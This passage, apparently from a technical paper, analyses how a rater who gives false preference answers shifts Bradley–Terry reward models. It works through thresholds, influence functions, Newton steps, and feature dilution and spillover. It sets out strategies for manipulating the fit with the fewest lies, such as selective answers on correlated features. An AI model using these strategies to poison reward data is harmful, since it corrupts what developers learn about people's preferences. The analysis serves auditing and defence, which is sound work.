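The rater needs fewer false answers to produce this shift as K grows, because only 2/K of all pairs include A. With 100 responses and a 10 per cent share, the rater's comparisons involving A make up 0.2 per cent of the pool. The shift depends on the rater's share of the comparisons involving A, which is still 10 per cent.

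If the rater also makes B lose every comparison, the gap between A and B grows. With a 10 per cent share, the gap is 0.268 for three responses and approaches 0.401, twice the shift from promoting A alone, as K increases. When K is large, A's and B's rewards depend almost entirely on their comparisons with the other responses, so raising A and lowering B contribute about equally to the gap.

### Pairs compared unequally often

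The matching condition holds for any schedule of comparisons, and each response's total wins still move linearly with the share if the rater labels the same mix of pairs as everyone else. But the fitted order may no longer match the order of win rates, because responses can face opponents of different strength. In the proof above, each response would need its own version of W, weighted by how often it faced each opponent.

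Suppose B wins 60 of 100 comparisons with A, A wins 810 of 900 comparisons with C, and B never meets C. A's overall win rate is 85 per cent and B's is 60 per cent, but the fit gives B the higher reward. It has two reward gaps to fit and only two compared pairs, so it reproduces each pair's win rate exactly. A rater who wants A ahead of B needs 16.7 per cent of the pool, the same share as with only two responses, and lying about C doesn't help. The formula G/(G + G′), applied to the overall win rates, would wrongly put A ahead before the rater had answered anything.

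Hamilton, Tawn and Firth explain that the fit corrects for the strength of opponents in a way equivalent to dividing a competitor's wins by an effective number of matches, which is smaller than the actual number if the opponents were stronger than average. Butler and Whelan suggest reporting each competitor's average predicted win rate against all the others, as if everyone had played everyone equally often. This average ranks competitors in the same order as the fit on any schedule, but if the schedule is unbalanced, it need not change linearly with the rater's share.

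The schedule alone can even change the order. In the original three-response example, with the same honest win rates, the fitted rewards of A and B are equal when raters compare A with B half as often as they compare either other pair. If they compare A with B less often than that, A moves ahead, though every rater is honest and B still wins 60 per cent of its direct comparisons with A. The three win rates don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, so the fitted rewards are a compromise that gives more weight to the pairs compared more often. If the rates did fit the model exactly, the schedule would make no difference in a large pool.

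*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) proves, for a wide class of preference-learning models, that slightly favouring one response over another in the data raises its fitted score relative to the other's. Under suitable convexity assumptions, adding any number of wins against the other response never lowers its relative score. Both results apply when only the comparisons between those two responses change. Suppose instead that honest raters find A, B and C equally good and compare them equally often, and another rater picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Each response gets one win and one loss from that rater, so A's score does not rise relative to B's.

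An operator who wants a ranking that doesn't depend on the schedule can estimate the win rate on each pair and average these rates with equal weight. Frauen and colleagues define Borda scores this way, using only the preference probabilities, and warn that Bradley–Terry rankings can be biased when preferences form cycles. If the misreporting rater has the same share on every pair, Borda scores move linearly with ε even on an unbalanced schedule, and the threshold G/(G + G′) applies again. The method assumes that every pair has some chance of being compared, which is realistic for a leaderboard of a few dozen language models but not for a reward model, which must score responses that no rater has seen.

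## Influence functions: the slope at a small share and its error

With two responses, the shift has an exact formula. With many responses or features, finding the new weights θ means solving the matching condition numerically for each share ε and each set of false answers. The influence function is the derivative of θ with respect to ε at ε = 0, and it depends only on the honest fit and the rater's answers. For small shares, multiplying it by ε estimates the shift without refitting.

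Frank Hampel introduced it in robust statistics in 1974 to measure how sensitive an estimate is to a little contamination. Let F be a distribution of data and T(F) the estimate it produces. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, give the definition as

influence of z = limit, as ε falls to 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_z) − T(F)] / ε,

where δ_z puts all its weight on the single data point z. The formula compares a clean pool with one in which copies of z make up a share ε, so it uses the absence baseline.

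Koh and Liang brought influence functions to machine learning in 2017 to estimate how a trained model would change without one of its training examples. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) restates their version, which adds weight to one example without taking any from the others. The version that does take weight from the others has the same derivative but gives different estimates for large groups.

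### The effect of one comparison

Let y be 1 if the first response in a comparison wins and 0 if it loses, and let S(θ) be the average of (y − σ(θ·x))x over the honest comparisons. The honest fit, θ₀, satisfies S(θ₀) = 0. If copies of one comparison (x, y) now make up a share ε of the pool, the new fit satisfies

(1 − ε)S(θ) + ε(y − σ(θ·x))x = 0.

Differentiate this with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The change in the two shares contributes −S(θ₀) + (y − σ(θ₀·x))x, whose first term is zero. The movement of θ contributes −H dθ/dε, where H is the information matrix, the average of σ(1 − σ)xxᵀ over the honest comparisons. (The factor σ(1 − σ) is the slope of σ.) These contributions sum to zero, so

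dθ/dε = H⁻¹(y − σ(θ₀·x))x.

H has an inverse only if the feature differences span every direction of θ. When each response has its own reward, one reward must be fixed at zero. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) does this when it gives the same formula for leaderboards.

Suppose 90 honest comparisons are evenly split and someone adds one pick of A. That pick's share of the data is 1/91, H is 0.25 and the residual, y − σ, is 0.5, so the estimated shift is (1/91) × 0.5/0.25, or 0.0220. The exact shift, log(46/45), is also 0.0220.

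The residual never exceeds 1 in size, which limits how far a single false answer on a given pair can move the fit. Its size is close to 1 when the answer contradicts a confident prediction and close to 0 when the answer matches one. If honest raters pick A once in a hundred comparisons, a pick of A has a residual of 0.99 and a pick of B has a residual of −0.01, so a pick of A moves the fit 99 times as far. The feature difference x has no such limit unless the features are bounded.

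H⁻¹ is large in directions of θ where there are few data, or where the fitted probabilities are near 0 or 1, which makes σ(1 − σ) close to zero. For two responses H = p(1 − p), so H⁻¹ rises from 4 at p = 0.5 to 101 at p = 0.01. An answer with a low fitted probability has a large residual, and H⁻¹ is also large in that direction, so the answer shifts the estimate a lot. At p = 0.01 the slope for a pick of A is 0.99 × 101 = 100, compared with 0.5 × 4 = 2 when the honest raters are evenly split.

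### The effect of a whole rater

A rater's influence is the average of the influences of all their answers. If the rater reports a win for the first response with frequency q(x), this average is H⁻¹E[(q(x) − σ(θ₀·x))x], where E is the average over pairs. By the matching condition, replacing the prediction σ(θ₀·x) with the honest frequency p(x) leaves the average unchanged, so

first-order shift = ε H⁻¹ E[(q(x) − p(x))x].

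This holds even if no reward reproduces the honest win rates. For two responses and a rater who always picks A, x = 1 and q = 1, so the slope is (1 − p)/(p(1 − p)) = 1/p, as before.

Replacing p(x) in the numerator with the rater's true frequency, t(x), estimates the shift from the truthful baseline. With p = 0.5, t = 0.1 and a 10 per cent share, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.9/0.25 = 0.360, and the exact value in the earlier table is 0.361.

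H is the only part of the truthful-baseline formula that depends on the predictions. Oyarhoseini and colleagues treat reversing an answer as removing the original and adding its opposite, and the absolute residuals of those two answers always add up to 1. Reversing an answer that was likely under the fit therefore has the same first-order effect as reversing an unlikely answer on the same pair.

The formula contains the rater's share but not the number of comparisons. Broderick and colleagues similarly find that the largest change that dropping a fixed fraction of the data can cause doesn't vanish in large samples, unlike a standard error.

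### Which false answers work best

Suppose the rater wants to raise one number, u·θ. If this is the reward gap between two responses, u is their feature difference. To first order, the rater changes it by

ε E[a(x)(q(x) − σ(θ₀·x))], where a(x) = uᵀH⁻¹x.

On each pair, a(x) measures how strongly a win for the first response pushes the target up. The expression is linear in q(x), so the best report is always an extreme one. The rater should pick the first response whenever a(x) is positive and the second whenever it is negative. The size of the residual is then the predicted probability of the answer the rater did not give, and the largest possible slope is

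E[|a(x)| × predicted probability of the opposite answer].

For two responses this is again 1/p. With more responses, the best answer on a pair may contradict the rater's opinion of both responses. In the earlier three-response example, honest raters put B first, A second and C third, and the fitted gap between A and B is −0.138. The table shows the best answers for a rater who wants to raise that gap.

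| Pair | a(x) | Best answer | Predicted probability of the opposite answer | Contribution to the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 8.28 | A | 0.534 | 1.47 |
| A against C | 4.05 | A | 0.366 | 0.49 |
| C against B | 4.22 | C | 0.666 | 0.94 |

Each contribution is one third of the product, because raters compare each pair equally often. The total slope is 2.91, so the rater needs a share of about 0.138/2.91, or 4.7 per cent, to close the gap. The exact threshold is 4.8 per cent. If the rater truthfully picks B over C, the slope falls to 1.50 and the estimated threshold rises to 9.2 per cent, while the exact threshold is 9.1 per cent.

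When each response has its own reward, the rater's best plan to first order is to always pick A and never pick B, whatever the honest win rates. For pairs with neither A nor B, the sign of a(x) depends on H, so the rater would need to know roughly how the honest fit scores the other responses.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues use the same rule in their strongest model of manipulation, but there the attacker also chooses the pair. The attacker scores both outcomes of every possible pair and adds the comparison with the largest effect. In the three-response example, putting every false answer on A against B would give a slope of 8.28 × 0.534 = 4.42, while a rater with assigned pairs gets only the average, 2.91.

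### How far the slope can be trusted

Slope times share treats H as fixed, but H changes as the rater moves the predictions. Differentiating the matching condition a second time gives the first correction. Let s(x) be the first-order shift in the reward gap on pair x. The first-order shift in u·θ can be written as

E[a(x)σ(1 − σ)s(x)],

and the second-order correction multiplies each pair's contribution to this average by (2σ − 1)s(x)/2. Since 2σ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the correction to each contribution is at most 10 per cent if s(x) stays below 0.2 in size on every pair. The percentage error in the total can still be larger if contributions from different pairs nearly cancel.

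For two responses and a rater who always picks A, s = ε/p, so the relative correction is ε(2p − 1)/(2p), as in the earlier expansion. The table shows where the linear range ends according to this term and according to the exact formula.

| Honest win rate (p) | Slope (1/p) | End of linear range, from the second-order term | End of linear range, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
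| 0.10 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0020 | 0.0024 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.00020 | 0.00023 |

The second-order term alone slightly underestimates the share at which the linear range ends, because later terms partly offset it. The slope overstates the shift in all four rows. Even a typical rater can fall outside the linear range when the honest raters are nearly unanimous. At the average PRISM share of 0.07 per cent and p = 0.001, slope times share is 0.70, while the exact shift is 0.53.

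### The Newton correction

A common refinement of the influence function is to take one step of Newton's method from the old fit. This step approximates the log-likelihood of the changed data by a quadratic and moves to the quadratic's maximum. The influence function does the same but uses the curvature of the original data. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, note that the Newton step is exact when the loss is quadratic, but that it needs a new matrix inverse for every group of data tested.

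If the misreporting rater considered here labels the same mix of pairs as everyone else, one Newton step gives exactly the same estimate as slope times share. H depends on the pairs and the predictions but not on the answers, so adding the rater's comparisons leaves the average curvature at θ₀ unchanged. The remaining error comes entirely from the change in curvature between the old fit and the new one.

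More steps help if the first one is small. At p = 0.01 and a share of 0.2 per cent, the first step gives a shift of 0.200 and the second corrects it to 0.183, which is correct to three decimals. At a share of 10 per cent, the first step moves the gap from −4.6 to 5.4, far past the correct −2.1, and the second moves it to about −194. A solver that limits its step size avoids this problem.

Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that a single step is accurate if the loss curves strongly enough near the end of the step and its curvature changes little along the way. In the 10 per cent example, the curvature rises from 0.0099 to 0.25 along the first step and then falls to 0.0045.

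The Newton step does help an operator who has the pooled fit and wants to know what it would be without the rater. Suppose A has 55 wins in 100 comparisons, and ten of those wins come from a rater who always picks A. Each of the ten answers has a residual of 0.45, and H is 0.2475. The influence estimate of the drop in the gap from removing the rater is 0.1 × 0.45/0.2475, or 0.182. The Newton step divides this by 0.9, because 90 per cent of the data remain, and gives 0.202. The exact drop is 0.201.

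When the rater labels the same pairs as everyone else, this factor is 1/(1 − ε) in every direction. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) derives a similar factor for removing copies of a single training example. The factor becomes very large in a direction that little of the other data covers, as it might for a rater who supplied nearly all the comparisons on some topic.

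In lopsided contests, both estimates from the pooled fit understate the rater's effect. With p = 0.01 and a 10 per cent share, the influence estimate for removing the rater is 0.92 and the Newton estimate is 1.02, but the exact change is 2.49. Multiplying the slope at the honest fit by the share gave 10. The rater's answers raise A's predicted win rate from 1 to 10.9 per cent, where the curvature is about ten times as large, so the rater's slope falls from 100 at the honest fit to 9.2 in the pooled fit. An operator who audits raters by their slopes will therefore underestimate the effect of those who have already shifted a near-unanimous vote. Refitting without the rater avoids this error.

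### Tests on groups of data

Many tests of influence functions use single examples, but one rater's answers form a group with a common cause. Errors in a random group partly cancel. A rater who always favours A pushes the fit in one direction, so the fit changes more and the first-order estimate is likely to be less accurate.

Koh and colleagues tested this on binary and multi-class logistic regression. A linear Bradley–Terry reward model is a kind of logistic regression. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training data. Most groups shared something, such as a class, similar features or a large effect on one test example. They removed each group in turn, retrained the model and compared the actual change with the influence estimate. The rank correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.89 to 0.99, but the estimates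 were often far off in size and usually too small.

Their experiments with naturally occurring groups come closer to the case of one rater. In a dataset about chemicals and diseases, the labels came from simple rules that each gave only positive or only negative answers, like a rater who always picks A. The estimated and actual effects of removing each rule had a rank correlation of 1. A rule's influence increased with the number of examples it labelled, but not with its accuracy.

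In MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, the groups were crowdworkers, and the rank correlation was lower, between 0.77 and 0.86 depending on the genre. The number of examples a worker contributed did not predict their influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, about 9 per cent of the data, and the model did worse on the test set when retrained without them. These workers wrote the sentences as well as labelling them, so they controlled the inputs x as well as the labels. A rater with assigned pairs controls only the labels, so their share should predict their influence better.

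Koh and colleagues also point out that an estimate that is too small for removing data tends to be too large for adding it. When a rater adds ten picks of A to 90 evenly split comparisons, the version of the estimate that leaves the weights of the other comparisons unchanged gives a shift of (10/90) × 2, or 0.222. The exact shift is 0.201. Using the rater's share of the final pool gives (10/100) × 2, or 0.200, which removes nearly all of the error.

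Basu and colleagues add a second-order term for large groups. On the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, it improved the correlation with retraining results by at least 15 per cent for groups drawn from a single class. The term depends on the difference between the group's average curvature and that of the whole dataset, so it is zero for a rater who labels the same pairs as everyone else. They drop another term, which contains the third derivative of the loss, because they assume it is small. That dropped term is the entire second-order error derived above, and for a Bradley–Terry model it includes the factor 1 − 2σ, which is far from zero when predictions are lopsided.

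The number of features also matters. Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse logistic regression with n examples and d normally distributed features. In that setting, the Newton step's error for the worst possible group of k examples is of order (k² + kd)/n², up to logarithmic factors, and the gap between the Newton and influence estimates is of order (k² + k^(1/2)d^(3/2))/n². The Newton step is clearly better when d is much larger than k, but has no clear advantage when k is much larger than d, because both quantities are then of order (k/n)², the square of the group's share. The proof assumes that k and d are both far below √n. In a pool of a million comparisons, the rater must therefore have supplied far fewer than 1,000, a share well under 0.1 per cent.

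With many features, a single comparison can supply much of the information about its own direction. The fraction it supplies is called its leverage. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for leverage by dividing each example's influence by one minus its leverage and summing the results. When they removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data from five datasets, the uncorrected estimates were typically too small, while the corrected ones were close to the actual effects.

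Without regularization, the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. For a dataset of film reviews with 512 features and 40,000 examples, it is about 1.3 per cent, and the correction made little difference there until the number of examples was reduced. The plain formula should therefore work for a reward with a few hundred features and tens of thousands of comparisons, if the shifts are small.

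The linear approximation has been more accurate in linear regression. In a simulation with 5,000 observations, Broderick and colleagues found it very good when they removed less than 2.5 per cent of the data, even though they chose the most influential observations. In a study of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households, the estimated average effect on household profit was −4.55 dollars. The influence function predicted that removing one particular household would raise the estimate by 4.95, to 0.4, and refitting gave the same result. But the curvature of linear regression doesn't depend on its coefficients, so it lacks the main source of error in lopsided Bradley–Terry fits, and the 2.5 per cent figure doesn't carry over to them.

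Influence estimates are better at ranking groups by their effect than at measuring the size of each effect, so it makes sense to use them to find candidate groups and then refit the model without those groups. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) do this for leaderboards in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, and found that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes was enough to change the top model. They recompute the scores exactly, so every reversal they report is real, but they acknowledge that the search can miss others.

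For neural networks, even the ranking can be wrong. Basu and colleagues tested the first-order and second-order estimates on a small MNIST network with two hidden layers. Both underestimated the effect of removing groups, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. A neural network's log-likelihood has no single peak in its parameters, so the derivation above doesn't guarantee that a refit will end up near the predicted point.

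## Rewards that are linear in features

A reward model has to score text that nobody has compared, so it can't learn a separate reward for each response. The weighted sum of features introduced earlier can score new text because it applies the same weights θ to every response.

If length is one of the features, a rater who always picks the longer of two recipes raises the weight on length, which raises the reward of every long response, including answers to medical questions that the rater never saw. If each response had its own reward, the rater's misreports about recipes could affect the rewards of other responses only through a chain of comparisons.

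Shared features also let a rater gain by lying about a feature they don't care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example against a method that estimates each rater's reward and maximizes the total. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). The first rater cares only about the first feature and the second rater only about the second, each with weight 1. If both are truthful, a has the higher total, 1 against 3/4. The first rater prefers b, and can get it by claiming a weight of −1 on the second feature, which only a has. This cuts a's total to 1/2. If these are the only two responses and the raters are equally active, the same lie also puts b ahead in a pooled fit, because a's pooled win rate falls from 53.0 to 47.2 per cent.

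How far θ moves depends on how the features vary from pair to pair.

### One feature at a time

Suppose the two responses in each comparison differ in only one feature, and by one unit. One pair differs only in length, the next only in politeness. Then x has a single non-zero entry, and the reward gap on a pair that differs in feature j is just the weight θ_j. The matching condition splits into a separate equation for each feature:

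σ(θ_j) = (1 − ε)p_j + εq_j,

where p_j is how often the honest raters pick the response with more of feature j, and q_j is how often the misreporting rater does. This is the two-response formula again, with the same share ε, so all the earlier tables apply to each weight separately. If the honest raters are evenly split, for example, a rater with a 10 per cent share who always picks the response with more of the feature adds 0.201 to its weight.

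The number of features doesn't appear in the equation. With 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over 100 features, each feature gets 100 comparisons, and 10 of those still come from a rater with a 10 per cent share. Adding features reduces the honest and false answers per feature in the same proportion. Sampling noise does increase, because each weight is estimated from fewer comparisons.

The shifts can also add up. Suppose the honest raters are indifferent to all 100 features and the misreporting rater always picks the response with more of whichever feature varies. Then every weight rises by 0.201. If a new response exceeds another by one unit on all 100 features, the fitted gap between them is 20.1, or odds of about 500 million to one, even though the pool contains no comparison of such a pair.

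### All features varying at once

Real pairs usually differ in many ways at once. A standard way to model this is to draw every entry of x independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the covariance matrix Σ is the identity. Let the honest raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with weights θ* of length s. Their reward gaps have standard deviation s across pairs. At s = 3, they pick the response with the higher reward in about 84 per cent of comparisons.

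The misreporting rater cares about a direction to which the honest raters are indifferent, given by a unit vector v orthogonal to θ*. On every pair, the rater picks the first response if v·x is positive and the second if it is negative. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, study the same model with normally distributed features and call the length of the parameter vector the inverse temperature. When it is zero, the answers are coin flips, and when it is infinite, they depend only on the sign of the reward gap. The honest raters here have an inverse temperature of 3, and the misreporting rater has an infinite one.

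Solving the matching condition looks like a job for a computer, but a classical result simplifies it. Stein's identity, which *Computationally Efficient Robust Estimation of Sparse Functionals* (2017) also applies to models of this family, holds for standard normal x and any sufficiently smooth function G:

E[G(x)x] = E[∇G(x)].

Take G(x) = σ(θ·x). Its gradient is σ′(θ·x)θ, where σ′ is the slope of σ, so

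E[σ(θ·x)x] = E[σ′(θ·x)]θ.

The right side is a positive number times θ. The left side of the matching condition therefore points along the fitted θ, and the honest raters' contribution points along θ*. The misreporting rater's answers jump from 0 to 1, so their contribution is easier to find directly. By symmetry it points along v, and its length is the average of the positive part of a standard normal variable, 1/√(2π). Multiplying the whole condition by √(2π) shows that the fitted θ points exactly along

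(1 − ε)κθ*/s + εv.

The number κ measures how consistently the honest raters follow their own reward. It is 0 if they flip coins and 1 if they never pick the response with the lower reward. Its exact value is an integral, but replacing σ(t) with Φ(t/1.7), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, is never off by more than about 0.01 and gives

κ ≈ s/√(1.7² + s²).

The fitted θ has a length of its own, and the same formula connects that length to the right side. Let m now stand for the length of the vector (1 − ε)κθ*/s + εv. Solving m = L/√(1.7² + L²) for L gives

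length of θ ≈ 1.7m/√(1 − m²).

At s = 3, κ is about 0.870. The table shows the fit for three shares. Its last column gives the fraction of pairs on which the pooled fit and the honest fit disagree about which response is better. For normal features, this fraction is the angle between the two fits divided by 180 degrees.

| Share (ε) | Weight along θ* | Weight along v | Length of θ | Pairs ranked differently |
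|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.17 | 0.28 | 2.19 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 1.41 | 0.69 | 1.57 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.50 | 27% |

Solving the exact logistic equations by numerical integration gives weights of 2.16 and 0.28 for the 10 per cent row. The approximation is a little worse further down the table, where the exact weights at a share of one half are 0.97 and 1.12.

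The number of features doesn't matter here either, because the result depends only on the directions θ* and v. But the rater's effect is now spread over the features that make up v, because each answer covers all the features together. If the honest raters are indifferent to everything (s = 0), the slope along v is 4/√(2π), or about 1.6, so a 10 per cent share gives a weight of 0.16 along v. A rater who wants to raise 100 weights equally therefore raises each by 0.016, compared with 0.201 when pairs differ in one feature at a time.

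### Dilution of the honest preference

The first 10 per cent of share takes 0.83 off the honest weight and adds only 0.28 to the rater's own direction. The slopes at ε = 0 differ even more. Under the same approximation they are

along v: √(1.7² + s²), and along θ*: −s(1 + s²/1.7²),

which at s = 3 are about 3.45 and −12.3. A rater with a small share erodes what the others want about three and a half times as fast as they add what they want themselves.

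The information matrix H explains the difference. Pairs with a large honest reward gap would be the most informative about the length of θ*, but honest raters' answers to them are nearly certain, so σ(1 − σ) is close to zero and these pairs add little to H. At s = 3, H is about 0.028 along θ* and 0.115 along v. The honest data therefore provide about a quarter as much information about the length of θ* as about the honest raters' indifference to v.

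This depends on honest raters being decisive. When s is below about 1.3, they pick the higher-reward response in at most roughly 71 per cent of comparisons, and the slope along v is the larger of the two.

Both slopes overstate the effect of larger shares. At a share of 10 per cent, multiplying the slope by the share gives a weight of 0.345 along v and a loss of 1.23 along θ*. The weight in the table is 0.28, and the actual loss is 0.83. The linear range ends at a share of about 4 per cent for the weight along v and about 2 per cent for the weight along θ*.

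Very little of the dilution comes from what the rater wants. The next table gives the fit for several ways of answering, all with s = 3 and a 10 per cent share.

| Rater's answers | Weight along θ* | Weight along v |
|---|---|---|
| No rater | 3.00 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 2.14 | 0 |
| By the sign of v·x | 2.17 | 0.28 |
| By a direction halfway between θ* and v | 2.81 | 0.23 |
| Always the response with the higher honest reward | 3.20 | 0 |
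| Always the response with the lower honest reward | 1.59 | 0 |

A rater who clicks at random shrinks the honest preference's component of the pooled estimate as much as one who promotes v, because both replace a tenth of the pool with answers that carry no information about θ*.

A halfway rater, who agrees with the others but wants to add a preference for v, can rate according to the sum of the two directions. This achieves about 84 per cent of the shift along v and lowers the honest weight by only 0.19. An operator looking for raters who disagree with the majority would also find this rater harder to spot.

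The rater's term in the matching condition has length at most ε, and only a rater who always follows the sign rule for some fixed direction reaches that bound. A rater whose answers follow a finite reward of length c along v contributes εκ(c) instead, where κ(c) = c/√(1.7² + c²). If the rater sincerely holds such a preference with c = 3, truthful answers already give a weight of 0.24 along v and lying adds less than 0.04, so most of this rater's effect comes from being included in the pool rather than from misreporting.

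Chi and Scott (2011) describe this shrinkage in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*. They point out that outliers in standard logistic regression make the coefficients "implode" towards zero, whereas people usually worry about estimates exploding. They cite a 2002 result by Croux and colleagues that, with p features, 2p outliers are enough to make the coefficient vector arbitrarily short. This doesn't mean that a rater with a tiny share could erase everyone else's preferences here, because those outliers can lie anywhere in feature space and a rater with assigned pairs can't choose x. Even a rater who always contradicts the honest ranking needs (1 − ε)κ = ε to bring θ to zero, which at s = 3 is a share of about 46 per cent.

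Whether shrinkage matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. Multiplying θ by a constant changes no rankings, and in the idealized formula for policy training it has the same effect as changing β. At a 10 per cent share, a developer who notices that the trained model responds weakly to the reward can multiply θ by 1.37 to restore its original length of 3. The fit then has a weight of 2.98 along θ* and 0.38 along v. This rescaling undoes nearly all of the dilution but also amplifies the rater's contribution.

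### When the features are not normal

The assumption that the features are independent can be relaxed. Erdogdu, Bayati and Dicker (2016), in *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems*, prove that if x is normal with mean zero and any covariance matrix Σ, the logistic fit is a multiple of the ordinary least-squares fit. Their proof applies Stein's identity only to the fitted side of the equation, so the result holds for any distribution of the answers. It therefore covers a pool that mixes honest and false answers, which no single reward generates.

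Least-squares coefficients are linear in the answers. The direction of the pooled fit is therefore the direction of

(1 − ε) × honest least-squares fit + ε × rater's least-squares fit,

and the only nonlinear step is finding one number, the scale. Erdogdu and colleagues turn this into a fast algorithm that computes the least-squares fit and then searches for the scale. An operator who wants to know how each of a thousand raters affects the fit could do the same, with one least-squares vector per rater and a one-dimensional search for each share. If the rater labels by the sign of v·x, their least-squares vector points along v even when Σ makes v correlated with other features, so the fit is still a combination of θ* and v.

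According to Erdogdu and colleagues, Fisher noted the logistic version of this result in the 1930s, Brillinger derived a more general version from Stein's lemma, and Li and Duan extended it to features with linear conditional means. Here, that condition means that among pairs with the same reward gap, the average x is proportional to the gap. The condition holds for jointly elliptical features, a family that includes the normal distribution, and generally fails with binary features, interactions or nonlinear terms. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a similar condition in testing logistic risk models.

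Pairs that differ in one feature at a time give a simple example of failure. Suppose the honest weights on two features are 1 and 3. The honest win rates are 73 and 95 per cent, and a least-squares fit to them gives weights in the ratio 1 to 1.96 instead of 1 to 3. The direction of the logistic fit then depends on where each win rate lies on the logit curve, and multiplying all the weights by the same number does not correct it.

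For a reward model with many features, the normal formula may still be a decent guide. Erdogdu and colleagues show that, for a broad class of random features, each logistic coefficient differs from the rescaled least-squares coefficient by at most order 1/p, where p is the number of features. If the weights are spread evenly, each is of order 1/√p, so the relative error shrinks as features are added. If a handful of binary features account for most of the reward, the bound guarantees much less.

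### Spillover between correlated features

So far, the misreporting rater's answers have shifted the weight of the feature they were about and reduced the weight of what the honest raters wanted. When features are correlated, those answers can also change the weight of a feature that no rater cares about.

Suppose the reward depends on two features, being long and citing a source, each equal to 1 if a response has it and 0 if not. In 60 per cent of pairs, one response has both features and the other has neither. In 20 per cent the responses differ only in length, and in the other 20 per cent only in citation. The honest raters are indifferent between the responses in every pair, so σ(1 − σ) is always 0.25. The information matrix H then has 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 on the diagonal and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 off the diagonal. Its inverse has 11.43 on the diagonal and −8.57 off the diagonal.

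The negative entries cause the spillover. To first order, the shift is εH⁻¹ times the average of (q − p)x, as derived earlier. The table gives the slopes for a rater who picks the longer response on some pairs and answers at random on the rest.

| When the rater always picks the longer response | Slope of the weight on length | Slope of the weight on citing |
|---|---|---|
| Only when length is the sole difference | 1.14 | −0.86 |
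| Only when the longer response also cites a source | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Whenever the lengths differ | 2.00 | 0 |

In the top row, a 10 per cent share raises the weight on length by 0.114 and lowers the weight on citing by 0.086. Solving the matching condition exactly gives the same figures to three decimals. The fitted model predicts that a response with a citation loses to an otherwise equal one without a citation in 52 per cent of comparisons, although every rater, including the misreporting one, splits evenly on such pairs.

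This happens because the fit has only two weights for three kinds of pair. Raising the weight on length matches the rater's answers on the pairs that differ only in length. It also raises the predicted win rate of long responses with citations, which the largest group of pairs contradicts. Lowering the weight on citing brings that prediction back down. The weight on citing falls by three quarters as much as the weight on length rises, which is the off-diagonal entry of H divided by the diagonal one (0.15/0.20).

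Correlation alone does not cause spillover into the other weight. In the bottom row, the rater favours length consistently, so a change in the weight on length explains all of their answers and the other weight does not need to change. The rater who labelled by the sign of v·x was consistent in the same way. Selective lying causes spillover, and so would an honest preference for length that applied only to some pairs.

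When the features are more strongly correlated, a rater can shift the weights about as much with fewer selective lies. Suppose the two features go together in 98 per cent of pairs, and the responses differ only in length in 1 per cent and only in citation in the other 1 per cent. The slopes in the top row become 1.01 and −0.99, about the same size as before, but the rater now needs biased answers on only 1 per cent of their comparisons. If the rater supplies 10 per cent of the pool, these answers make up a thousandth of it. Almost all the other data determine only the sum of the two weights, so the difference between them depends on the rare pairs in which only one feature differs.

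The earlier formula a(x) = uᵀH⁻¹x gives the direction and relative size of the spillover from one pair to any other, with u set to the other pair's feature difference. Wojtowicz and colleagues extend this calculation to people's welfare. In their model, the effect on total welfare of giving slightly more weight to one rater's answers on one query is the gap between that rater's choice rate and the model's prediction, multiplied by the sensitivity of total welfare to that query. This sensitivity equals x·η, where the vector η is the same for every rater and query. An operator could therefore calculate η once and use it to find the queries where a false answer would do the most harm. However, the calculation requires an estimate of what people truly want, and misreporting corrupts the answers that estimate would come from.

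### What a fixed list of features leaves out

The calculations above assume that the features stay fixed and that a weighted sum of them captures what raters care about. The second assumption is weaker than it sounds, because Wojtowicz and colleagues assume only that the reward is linear in the chosen features, not in the raw properties of the text. If raters like length up to a point, the developer can add a feature for excess length. If they like length in essays but not in jokes, the developer can add a length feature that is non-zero only for essays. A feature that describes only the prompt is useless by itself, because it has the same value for both responses and cancels in x.

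Adding features can limit how far the effects of false answers spread, just as it can for real preferences. If length in recipes and length elsewhere are separate features, false answers about recipes no longer affect the estimated rewards for medical questions, unless other features link the two. However, each weight is then estimated from fewer comparisons.

Leaving a relevant feature out has the opposite effect. If the developer in the example with length and citations records only length, a rater who always picks the response with a citation, and answers at random when citations don't differ, raises the weight on length. The longer response gets the rater's vote whenever only it cites a source, and length is the only recorded feature that can account for those votes. The slope is 0.3/0.20 = 1.5, so a 10 per cent share adds 0.15 to the weight on length. If the developer had recorded both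 features, the same answers would have moved only the weight on citing. Someone inspecting the fitted weights would wrongly suspect a rater of promoting long responses.

The number of features needed is an empirical question. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to preferences between language-model responses. They reduced the output of a fixed text encoder to 15 interpretable dimensions and fitted weights for 2,387 annotators. They describe the 15 dimensions as a convenience and don't claim that so few are enough in practice.

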